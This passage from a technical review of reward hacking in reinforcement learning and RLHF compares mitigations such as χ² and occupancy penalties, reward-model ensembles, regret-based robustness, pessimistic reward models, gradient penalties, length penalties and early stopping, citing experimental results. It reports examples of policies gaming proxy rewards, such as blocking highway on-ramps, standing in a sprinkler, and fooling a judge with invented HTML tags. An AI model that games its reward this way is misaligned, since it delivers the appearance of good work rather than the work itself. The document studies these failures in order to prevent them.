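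They also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates against a baseline were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, χPO and DPO perform equally well, within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. Comparing them at the same β also favors χPO, because its penalty is DPO's plus another term.

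The guarantee covers only errors that come from having too few comparisons, because the theory defines the true reward as whatever function produced them. If raters favor long answers, more data makes the reward model reproduce that bias more accurately, so ε shrinks while the gap between the raters' preferences and what the designers want stays the same. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as the range of rewards grows, and it assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this type without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

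### Hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Hand-written rewards have no training data, so the argument for χPO doesn't apply to them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, a few automated cars help regulate the flow. A designer might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The best policy for this reward blocks the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway move fast while those on the ramps never arrive.

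Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy, which they call the *base policy*. This requirement excludes proxies that never had anything to do with the goal, but it allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy never or hardly ever reaches. Earlier work on robust decision-making often assumed a fixed maximum error everywhere, but they found, like Everitt and colleagues, that realistic cases violate that assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy had. This is narrower than the definition used so far, which counts a policy as soon as its true reward begins to fall after rising.

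Their bound takes one more use of Cauchy–Schwarz. Rescale both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, proxy minus ρ times true reward, then has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². Moving to another policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

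with both gains in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward must have improved if the proxy reward has risen by more than 0.44 standard deviations. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.87, and since no policy with χ² = 1 can raise the proxy by more than one standard deviation, there is little room left.

The penalty here is the square root of χ², which makes the threat model especially simple. For any policy, an error with mean zero and standard deviation *s* can do at most *s* times the root of χ² in damage, and an adversary can reach this bound by making the error proportional to *w* − 1. As in regression, the unsquared penalty corresponds to a fixed set of errors, and the penalty's weight directly gives the size of that set.

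The bound can certify an improvement, but it may fail to do so even when one is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the right-hand side never rises above zero for any policy, so maximizing it is safe but guarantees no improvement.

### Actions or states

The χ² divergence in this bound compares *occupancy measures* rather than action probabilities. An occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The distinction matters whenever small changes in behavior accumulate.

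Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving a good state at each step, the trained policy has a 2% chance, and neither can return. The KL divergence between their choices is about 0.004 at each step. After 100 steps, the base policy has a 37% chance of still being in the good state, and the trained policy has only a 13% chance. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked close to it, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

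They prove that this weakness is general. For a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ² at any weight, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalized score but has a lower true reward than the base policy.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical, since the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the response ends the episode. For KL this remains true if each token counts as an action, because the text so far records every earlier choice. It fails for χ² if the per-token values are added, because χ² compounds over tokens. For example, 100 independent tokens with a χ² of 0.05 each give a response with a χ² of about 130, while the per-token values add up to only 5. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ as language models use tools and hold long conversations, where different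 actions can lead to the same state and the environment responds unpredictably.

No formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural network's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the density ratio. The following table gives the median true reward over five runs. For each penalty, it uses the weight that worked best:

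| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action | Same as action |
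| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the tomato game, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. For RLHF, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

Training without a penalty produced policies that did worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalties on action probabilities prevented this collapse but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The occupancy penalty came close to the −43.4 that training on the true reward achieved in glucose control, but it recovered only about a tenth of the possible gain in the pandemic simulator.

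The evidence for using occupancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing χ² over KL. Outside the tomato game, changing the divergence made much less difference than switching to occupancy did in glucose control, and the gap in RLHF is within the variation between runs. Penalizing only the states visited, not the actions, gave mixed results. With KL, this version had the best result in the pandemic simulator (−10.24), but with χ² it hardly improved on the base policy in traffic (−2.18).

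Choosing the weight is harder outside the laboratory, where designers can't measure which weight gives the highest true reward. Under the theory, the weight should be the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), and designers could estimate ρ by having people carefully rate a sample of the base policy's behavior. But if a one-point hack occurs once in a million responses, the error's standard deviation is 0.001. A weight of 0.001 is just enough to cancel the reward for always hacking, because the root of χ² for that policy is 1,000. A sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly not include the hack, so an otherwise accurate proxy would appear to need no penalty.

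In theory, the χ² penalty should have the greatest advantage over the KL penalty when reward errors are heavy-tailed, and a later test by Zhang and colleagues with artificially heavy tails supports this. Both penalties prevented a collapse in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, which used ordinary rewards that were apparently light-tailed.

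## What is assumed when the reward itself is lowered for uncertainty?

*Pessimism* lowers the reward only where its estimate is uncertain, whereas a limit on distance from a reference policy discourages every unfamiliar response, including those that the proxy scores correctly. Pessimism assumes that engineers can tell where the reward is likely to be wrong. They usually look for disagreement among several reward models, which can reveal mistakes that only some of the models make but not mistakes that they all share.

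### Three ways to combine reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that engineers train for the same purpose, often on the same comparisons but from different random starting points. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied three rules for combining the scores that the members give a response:

- *Mean.* The reward is the average score.
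- *Minimum.* The reward is the lowest score.
- *Mean minus variance.* The reward is the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where engineers choose λ.

The ensembles had three to ten members, and the two pessimistic rules, which use either the minimum score or the mean minus λ times the variance, reduced reward hacking. Suppose nine of ten members correctly score a response at 0 and the tenth scores it at 10. The mean is 1, so a policy can still gain reward from one member's mistake. The minimum is 0. The variance is 9, so with λ = 1 the variance-penalized score is −8.

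Averaging is enough if the members' errors are small and independent, because they then largely cancel. As Coste and colleagues point out, taking the minimum prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. But a single mistaken low score can rule out a good response. The variance rule assumes that the members disagree most where they are most wrong. It lowers the reward whenever they disagree, even when most members underrate a good response and one gets it right.

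### An adversary who reweights the members

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one worst case. They treat the reward of each response as a random quantity with a distribution *p*. For an ensemble of *K* members, each member's score has probability 1/*K*. An adversary may replace *p* with another distribution *Q*, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of *Q* from *p*. The algebra is the same as for the KL penalty, with the members' scores in place of responses:

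$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\log\frac{p\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Q}\Big]\;\ge\;-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary reaches the right-hand side by making *Q* proportional to *p* e^(−*r*/β), which shifts weight to the members with the lowest scores. The right-hand side is therefore the *effective reward*, the score that training should use for this response. Since β now scales the adversary's penalty for moving *Q* away from *p*, a larger β means less pessimism.

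Suppose that eight of ten members score a response at 1 and two object, scoring it at 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.16. For different values of β, the result is:

| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the two objectors | 22% | 40% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Effective reward | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.161 | 0.016 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.792 | 0.720 | 0 | −7.2 |

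As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. The variance rule comes from expanding the logarithm:

$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\dots$$

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all terms after the variance term are zero, so the rule is exact with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, it is an approximation that holds for large β. In the example, the rule gives a value below every member's score when β is less than 0.1. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores can justify such a value.

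They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the later terms are too hard to estimate. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The exact formula also tends to deduct too little when it uses only a few scores, because its result can't fall below the lowest score. If the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 and β is 0.1, the correct deduction is 0.45, but the lowest of five scores is on average only 0.35 below the mean. A value below every member's score can therefore be reasonable if the members are a sample from a wider range of plausible rewards.

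For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for this adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, though they say the two values need not be equal. Raising this shared β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy but also makes the reward less pessimistic.

The same exponential formula appears in methods that take the reward as given, so a method called "robust" doesn't necessarily protect against reward hacking. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) divides each response into stretches of text and lets an adversary put more weight on those with the highest training loss. With a KL limit on the adversary, the loss takes the exponential form, and with a χ² limit it becomes roughly the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The method aims to keep a model accurate when the wording or format of a problem changes,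 and it raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by 4.4 percentage points. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) addresses users whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

### Why a Bayesian derivation gives the opposite sign

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty treats e^(*r*/β) as a likelihood. If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average this likelihood over *p*, which gives an effective reward of

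$$+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This value is never below the mean, and for a normal distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty now raises the reward, because the exponential grows so fast that a chance of a very high reward outweighs an equal chance of a very low one.

The opposite sign comes from the exponential likelihood, not from Bayesian reasoning in general. An engineer who maximizes the expected reward, averaged over *p*, minus a KL penalty uses only the mean reward.

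When the reward is a single number, the Bayesian and adversarial readings lead to the same policy. With an uncertain reward, they can differ enormously. Take the hack that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses, and let eight of ten members score it at 1 and two at 0, while all of them score every other response at 0. With β = 0.1 for both the policy and the adversary, the best policies are:

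| Rule | Reward for the hack | Factor on its probability | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approving member alone | 1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| Bayesian average | 0.978 | 17,621 | 64% |
| Mean | 0.8 | 2,981 | 23% |
| Adversary | 0.161 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

Before rescaling, each member alone would multiply the hack's probability by either 22,026 or 1. The Bayesian rule takes the arithmetic mean of these ten factors, averaging the scores takes their geometric mean, and the adversary's rule takes their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Under the adversary's rule, two members with a factor of 1 are therefore enough to keep the hack rare. They would also keep a correct answer rare if the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 responses and they mistakenly assign it a factor of 1.

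Hahami and colleagues prefer the pessimistic version for preventing reward hacking. Their paper contains no experiments, so the case for it rests on the derivation and earlier ensemble results.

### When the members agree and are wrong

If all ten members score the hack at 1, the variance is zero and every rule in the table gives a reward of 1. The hack then makes up 69% of responses, the same as with a single reward model. The adversary can only shift weight among the members' scores, so it can't account for the possibility that all of them are too high.

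Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem in practice when they used ensembles of reward models to train policies and to pick the best of several responses. Ensembles did better than single reward models, but some hacks survived because all the members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles whose members started from different pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

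Disagreement among ensemble members may miss most of their error. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of ten members still has an error variance of 0.82, but the variance among their scores is only 0.2 on average, because it reflects only the part of the error that they don't share. Increasing λ can't correct for this, since the shared part may be large on responses where the members agree closely.

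Ensemble members that learn from the same comparisons share any bias in them, such as a preference for long answers. An ensemble is therefore better suited to errors from chance in training than to errors from the raters. According to Hahami and colleagues, correlation between members also explains why Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. The minimum uses only one score and discards the others, which would have helped to average out random errors.

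Pessimism also needs scores whose spread matches their actual uncertainty. Ordinary reward-model training records a comparison the same way whether 51% or 99% of raters would agree with it, and Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping such degrees of confidence in the training data. Each ensemble member is also another large model to store and run, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

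### A KL penalty on selected samples

Disagreement between reward models can also determine where to apply a KL penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators and penalizes only about 10% of the samples in each batch. It scores each image by the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models, and penalizes the images with the highest scores. Unlike a variance, this score is high only when the proxy rates an image more favorably than the other models do. The method assumes that the proxy's errors on the unpenalized images are harmless.

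In one test, the proxy measured whether an image contained the requested text. He and colleagues also scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training. After 600 steps, the results were:

| | Text accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| KL penalty on all samples | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

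GARDO nearly matched unpenalized training on the proxy without losing image quality. On a second task, composing scenes from several objects, it also matched unpenalized training on the proxy, but its HPSv3 score dropped to 9.27. The experiments don't isolate the effect of selecting samples, because GARDO also periodically resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. Without that extra weight, its HPSv3 score on the text task was 9.22.

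### Regret instead of value

Wang and colleagues, who compared worst-case value with worst-case regret, allow for reward errors without using an ensemble. They define the uncertainty set by a limit on Wasserstein distance, which lets the adversary change the rewards for a prompt by at most δ in total.

As before, the worst error for a policy's value lowers the reward of its most probable response. The worst error for its regret is different. Suppose that response *i* is the best under the changed rewards. Raising its reward by one point adds 1 − π_i to the regret, because the policy itself receives only the fraction π_i of the increase. Lowering another response *j* by a point adds π_j, which is never more than 1 − π_i. The adversary therefore does best to spend the whole budget on raising one response, and the worst-case regret is

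$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r].$$

The response that attains the maximum has a high proxy reward but too little probability under the policy. Protecting value thus means preparing for a proxy that overrates what the policy usually does, while limiting regret means preparing for one that underrates an alternative. (If the policy always gives the same response, the two errors cause the same regret.)

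In the earlier example of two responses with proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the best policies give the first response this often:

| Budget δ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 51% |

The policy that protects value switches from always giving the higher-scoring response to an even split as soon as δ exceeds the gap of 0.2. Its penalty doesn't depend on which response is most probable. The policy that minimizes regret moves gradually toward an even split, keeping more probability on the higher-scoring response. With many responses, it always gives the top one when δ is small enough. As δ grows, it adds others in order of proxy reward and approaches a uniform distribution over all of them.

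As with the entropy bonus, a uniform policy is not a cautious choice for a language model. The set doesn't depend on a reference policy, so it treats an error on a common response the same as an error on a string of random tokens.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward, minimizing regret gives at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case value, for the same δ. This helps explain why maximizing worst-case value can be too conservative. But when the ranking is correct, no hedging is needed, because always giving the top-ranked response would be best. The theorem therefore compares how much true reward the two methods lose when the proxy is harmless, not how well they resist a hack that the proxy ranks too high.

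#### The experiment

Their experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to answer prompts from a public set of conversations. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model served as the gold evaluator. The two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs of responses. None of the runs used a KL penalty. Besides PPO, the baselines included GRPO, which rates each response relative to others for the same prompt. Averaged over five runs, the highest gold rewards during training, measured as gains over the initial model, were:

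| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, hard version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case value (ordinary DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Both regret versions add a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses that have a high proxy reward and a low probability. The hard version gives the whole bonus to one of the 16 responses sampled for a prompt, while the soft version spreads it over all of them. In the soft version, the budget also grows with the policy's divergence from the initial model, so this version again depends on a reference policy. A rare hack with a high proxy reward also qualifies for the bonus, so the bonus can't be what prevents hacking.

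Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result for worst-case value to too much pessimism. The theory supports this explanation, but the measurements fit it less well. An overly pessimistic policy should have a lower proxy reward or stay closer to the initial model. At its peak, however, the worst-case-value policy matched the best regret policy in both proxy reward and distance from the initial model, yet the gold evaluator scored its responses much lower.

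Other differences may also have contributed. Worst-case value had a fixed budget, while the winning method's budget grew during training. The hard version of regret did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so replacing value with regret is not enough on its own. The researchers also chose the regret method's settings using the gold evaluator, which engineers training a real system don't have. The methods performed much more alike with a better proxy that agreed with the gold evaluator on 95.2% of pairs.

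The ensemble results don't show whether ensembles help, because the five members were smaller models of different types, not copies of the single proxy. Subtracting the variance from the mean worked slightly better than using the mean alone.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble contains a few reward models that fit the comparisons. Engineers can also search for the most pessimistic one that fits them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then adjust it to minimize

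$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]+c\,L(r).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses chosen by best-of-*n* sampling with the current reward model, and the second is the same average for responses from a reference policy. *L*(*r*) measures how badly the reward model predicts the human comparisons, and *c* is its weight. At each step, the method lowers the score of the response that best-of-*n* sampling picks, relative to the reference. The score stays high only if lowering it would conflict with the comparisons.

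The implied uncertainty set consists of the reward models that explain the data about as well as the best one. Scoring all responses with the worst model in this set is less pessimistic than taking the lowest score for each response separately. Suppose one model scores two responses at 1 and 0, while another scores them at 0 and 1. An even split between the responses earns 0.5 whichever model is right. Taking the lowest score for each response gives both a 0, which undervalues the split.

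Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 billion parameters and *n* = 64. After training policies with PPO, they had a larger language model compare the summaries with ones that people had written. The win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets, were:

| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
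| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward collapsed, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the result worse, which suggests that the combination was too conservative. Xu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is unnecessary when the reward is already pessimistic. A policy can also move very far from its reference, here by 114 nats, and remain good, at least according to this judge.

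However, the pessimistic reward without the penalty is only 0.6 points better than the ordinary reward with it. The theory also doesn't cover the winning policy, because its guarantee is for best-of-*n* policies, which have a divergence of only about 3 nats at *n* = 64. The winning policy has a divergence of 114 nats, so it gives responses that could hardly have been tested during the adjustment. Its good performance is therefore an experimental result that may not carry over to other tasks. When the model had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, the method scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. In that experiment the judge had also supplied the training preferences, so the raters and the true reward agreed by design.

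### A supervised loss as the penalty

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, set up a similar contest between a policy and an adversarial reward model but kept the KL penalty. This leads to a surprisingly familiar training objective. As in DPO, a reward *r* equals β log[π_r(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] plus a term that is the same for every response, where π_r is the best policy for *r*. That term is also the highest penalized reward, so it cancels when we subtract the average reward of a baseline policy, as Xu and colleagues also do:

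$$\max_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]
=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\log\pi_r(y)]+\text{constant}.$$

The constant doesn't depend on *r*. The remaining term is β times the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. The adversary also has to predict the human comparisons, and when the reward is written in terms of π_r, the loss for these predictions is the DPO loss. Solving the contest therefore amounts to running DPO with an added supervised loss, without training an adversary.

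The supervised loss assumes that the true reward could be any reward that fits the comparisons, including the one least favorable to the trained policy relative to the baseline, even though an engineer might add the loss just to keep the text fluent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this method won 34.0% of comparisons on summaries, against 38.8% for plain DPO, so an exact derivation didn't guarantee a better model.

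Like χPO's guarantee, this protection covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from the raters' own biases. A reward model without those biases predicts the raters' choices badly, so the adversary is unlikely to choose it, even if it is the true reward.

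## What do penalties on sharpness, length, training time and side effects assume?

Each of these methods guards against one kind of reward error and misses most others. Penalizing sharpness helps if false rewards are narrow peaks, and penalizing length helps if the proxy rewards each extra word too much. Stopping early helps if the proxy points in roughly the right direction. Penalizing side effects helps if the designers forgot to reward leaving things alone. The last three methods can be derived from an exact worst case over reward errors, but the argument for penalizing sharpness needs assumptions that text doesn't satisfy.

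### Sharpness

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the policy gradient ∇*J*, the gradient of the average proxy reward *J* with respect to the model's parameters φ. Training then maximizes

$$J(\varphi)-\beta\,\|\nabla J(\varphi)\|_2^2 .$$

As in sharpness-aware minimization, the gradient norm approximates the largest loss of reward that a small change in the parameters can cause. Because the penalty squares this norm, the weight β doesn't directly give the size of the errors, just as the weight doesn't in textbook ridge regression. The penalty equals the approximate loss over a distance of β‖∇*J*‖, so a fixed β covers smaller parameter changes as the gradient shrinks.

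For each update, the method computes a second gradient at nearby parameters, reusing the same responses. In one set of runs, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

So far the adversary changes the parameters and leaves the reward alone. Ackermann and colleagues connect this to reward errors in three steps:

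1. Penalizing the gradient steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes in the parameters hardly lower the proxy reward.
2. Changing the parameters changes the policy's actions. Near a flat maximum, similar actions therefore tend to have similar proxy rewards, and the policy rarely produces a *sharp pair*, meaning two similar actions with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes smoothly, similar actions also have similar true rewards. The proxy must then be wrong about the difference between the two actions in a sharp pair.

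The last step comes with a formula. Let *K* be the gap in proxy reward above which a pair counts as sharp, *D* the largest difference in true reward between two similar actions, and σ the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a reward difference into a probability. If *K* exceeds *D*, the reward model's loss on pairs of the policy's actions exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(D)\big)^2\;P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

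For *K* = 3 and *D* = 0.5, the factor multiplying the probability is 0.22. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

This is only a lower bound on the reward model's error. Removing every sharp pair lowers the bound to zero, but the actual error may still be large. The argument therefore shows that sharp peaks in the proxy are false, but it doesn't show that flat regions are accurate.

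The second step also assumes that the policy draws continuous actions, such as the angles of a robot's joints, from a normal distribution of fixed width. A language model chooses among discrete tokens, and there is no obvious distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representation, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. Even then, the true reward for a math problem may not be smooth, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Because of these two problems, which they acknowledge, the case for using the penalty on language models depends on experiments.

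#### The experiments

The largest effects came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models with either an exact check of the answer or a score from a judge, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer. Both versions also gave points for correct formatting. The percentages of test problems solved were:

| | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Exact check, 0.5B policy | Exact check, 1.5B policy |
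|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to satisfy the judge and lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In runs with the smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which fits the idea that this hack was a sharp peak.

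The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than it appears from the table. Ackermann and colleagues took both penalty weights from other experiments without tuning them, but tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty. They also repeated runs only for the smaller policy. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by three to four points even with an exact check of the answer. They attribute this to unpenalized policies concentrating on the easy formatting points. But the penalty may simply make training more stable, in which case some of its advantage with the judge is unrelated to reward errors.

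The penalties were tuned on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A policy with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For two smaller policies, the gradient penalty led the KL penalty by only 1.6 points. The same model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test covers errors in learning those preferences but not biases in them.

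#### Why resetting the reference policy may help

The same idea may explain why resetting the reference policy during training helps, even though in theory it leads to the same optimal policy as a weaker KL penalty. When a gold reward model judged summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters from 62.2% to 78.1%. A model almost three times as large reached only 68.5% without resets.

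Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell again once the reward had leveled off. The sharpness of the maximum fell too, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. Each new stage therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. Lowering β in stages also helped, but less. Resets didn't help a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which won 82.0% of comparisons with them and 82.5% without.

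#### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues concede that the penalty may favor a maximum that is flat but wrong. The penalty could then even cause reward hacking, and an engineer monitoring the gradient norm would see nothing unusual. The researchers didn't observe this and know of no proxy reward with such a maximum.

A sharpness penalty seems likely to miss a bias toward long answers. If each extra word adds a little reward, similar responses have similar proxy rewards, so there are no sharp differences to penalize. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good response, because the gradient vanishes for any policy that always gives the same response.

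### Length

The usual remedy for a bias toward length is to subtract a fixed amount β for each word. Suppose that the proxy overrates every response by *c* points per word, and that engineers know only that *c* lies between zero and β. If ℓ(*y*) is the number of words in response *y*, the worst case is

$$\min_{0\le c\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(y)-c\,\ell(y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(y)] .$$

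The adversary chooses *c* = β whatever the policy does, because every response has a positive length. Unlike the KL penalty, the length penalty therefore does not reward hedging. It corrects the proxy as if the bias were exactly β per word.

A length penalty can overcorrect. Suppose a 200-word response has a proxy reward of 1.0 and a 500-word response has 1.5. With a penalty of β = 0.002 per word, their scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so training prefers the short response. If the real bias is only 0.001 per word, their true rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, so the long response is better.

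An engineer with an estimate *c*₀ of the bias, accurate to within δ, can do better by measuring length from some typical length ℓ₀. If the policy's average length is ℓ̄, the worst case is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-c_0(\bar\ell-\ell_0)-\delta\,|\bar\ell-\ell_0| .$$

The middle term corrects the estimated bias. The last term discourages answers that are much longer or shorter than usual, because an error in the estimate most affects comparisons between answers of very different lengths.

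The simple penalty also covers errors unrelated to length. It is an average over responses, so it covers any error of at most βℓ(*y*) on each response. At β = 0.002, the proxy can overrate a 300-word response by up to 0.6 points for any reason without breaking the guarantee. But the penalty doesn't discourage such errors, because two 300-word responses receive the same penalty. If the proxy overrates one of them by half a point, training will still favor it.

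Controlling length still lets a policy exploit whatever else the proxy overrates. In their GSM8K runs, Ackermann and colleagues limited every response to 768 tokens, and the unpenalized policy fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. A hard limit is cruder than a length penalty, but neither distinguishes useful tokens from superfluous ones.

### Training time

Stopping training early limits how far a policy can follow the proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues work out when to stop. They treat each reward function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every combination of state and action, ignoring differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward point the same way, the two rewards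 rank all policies alike. Their method assumes that the angle between the arrows is at most some known θ.

#### Why the true reward turns around

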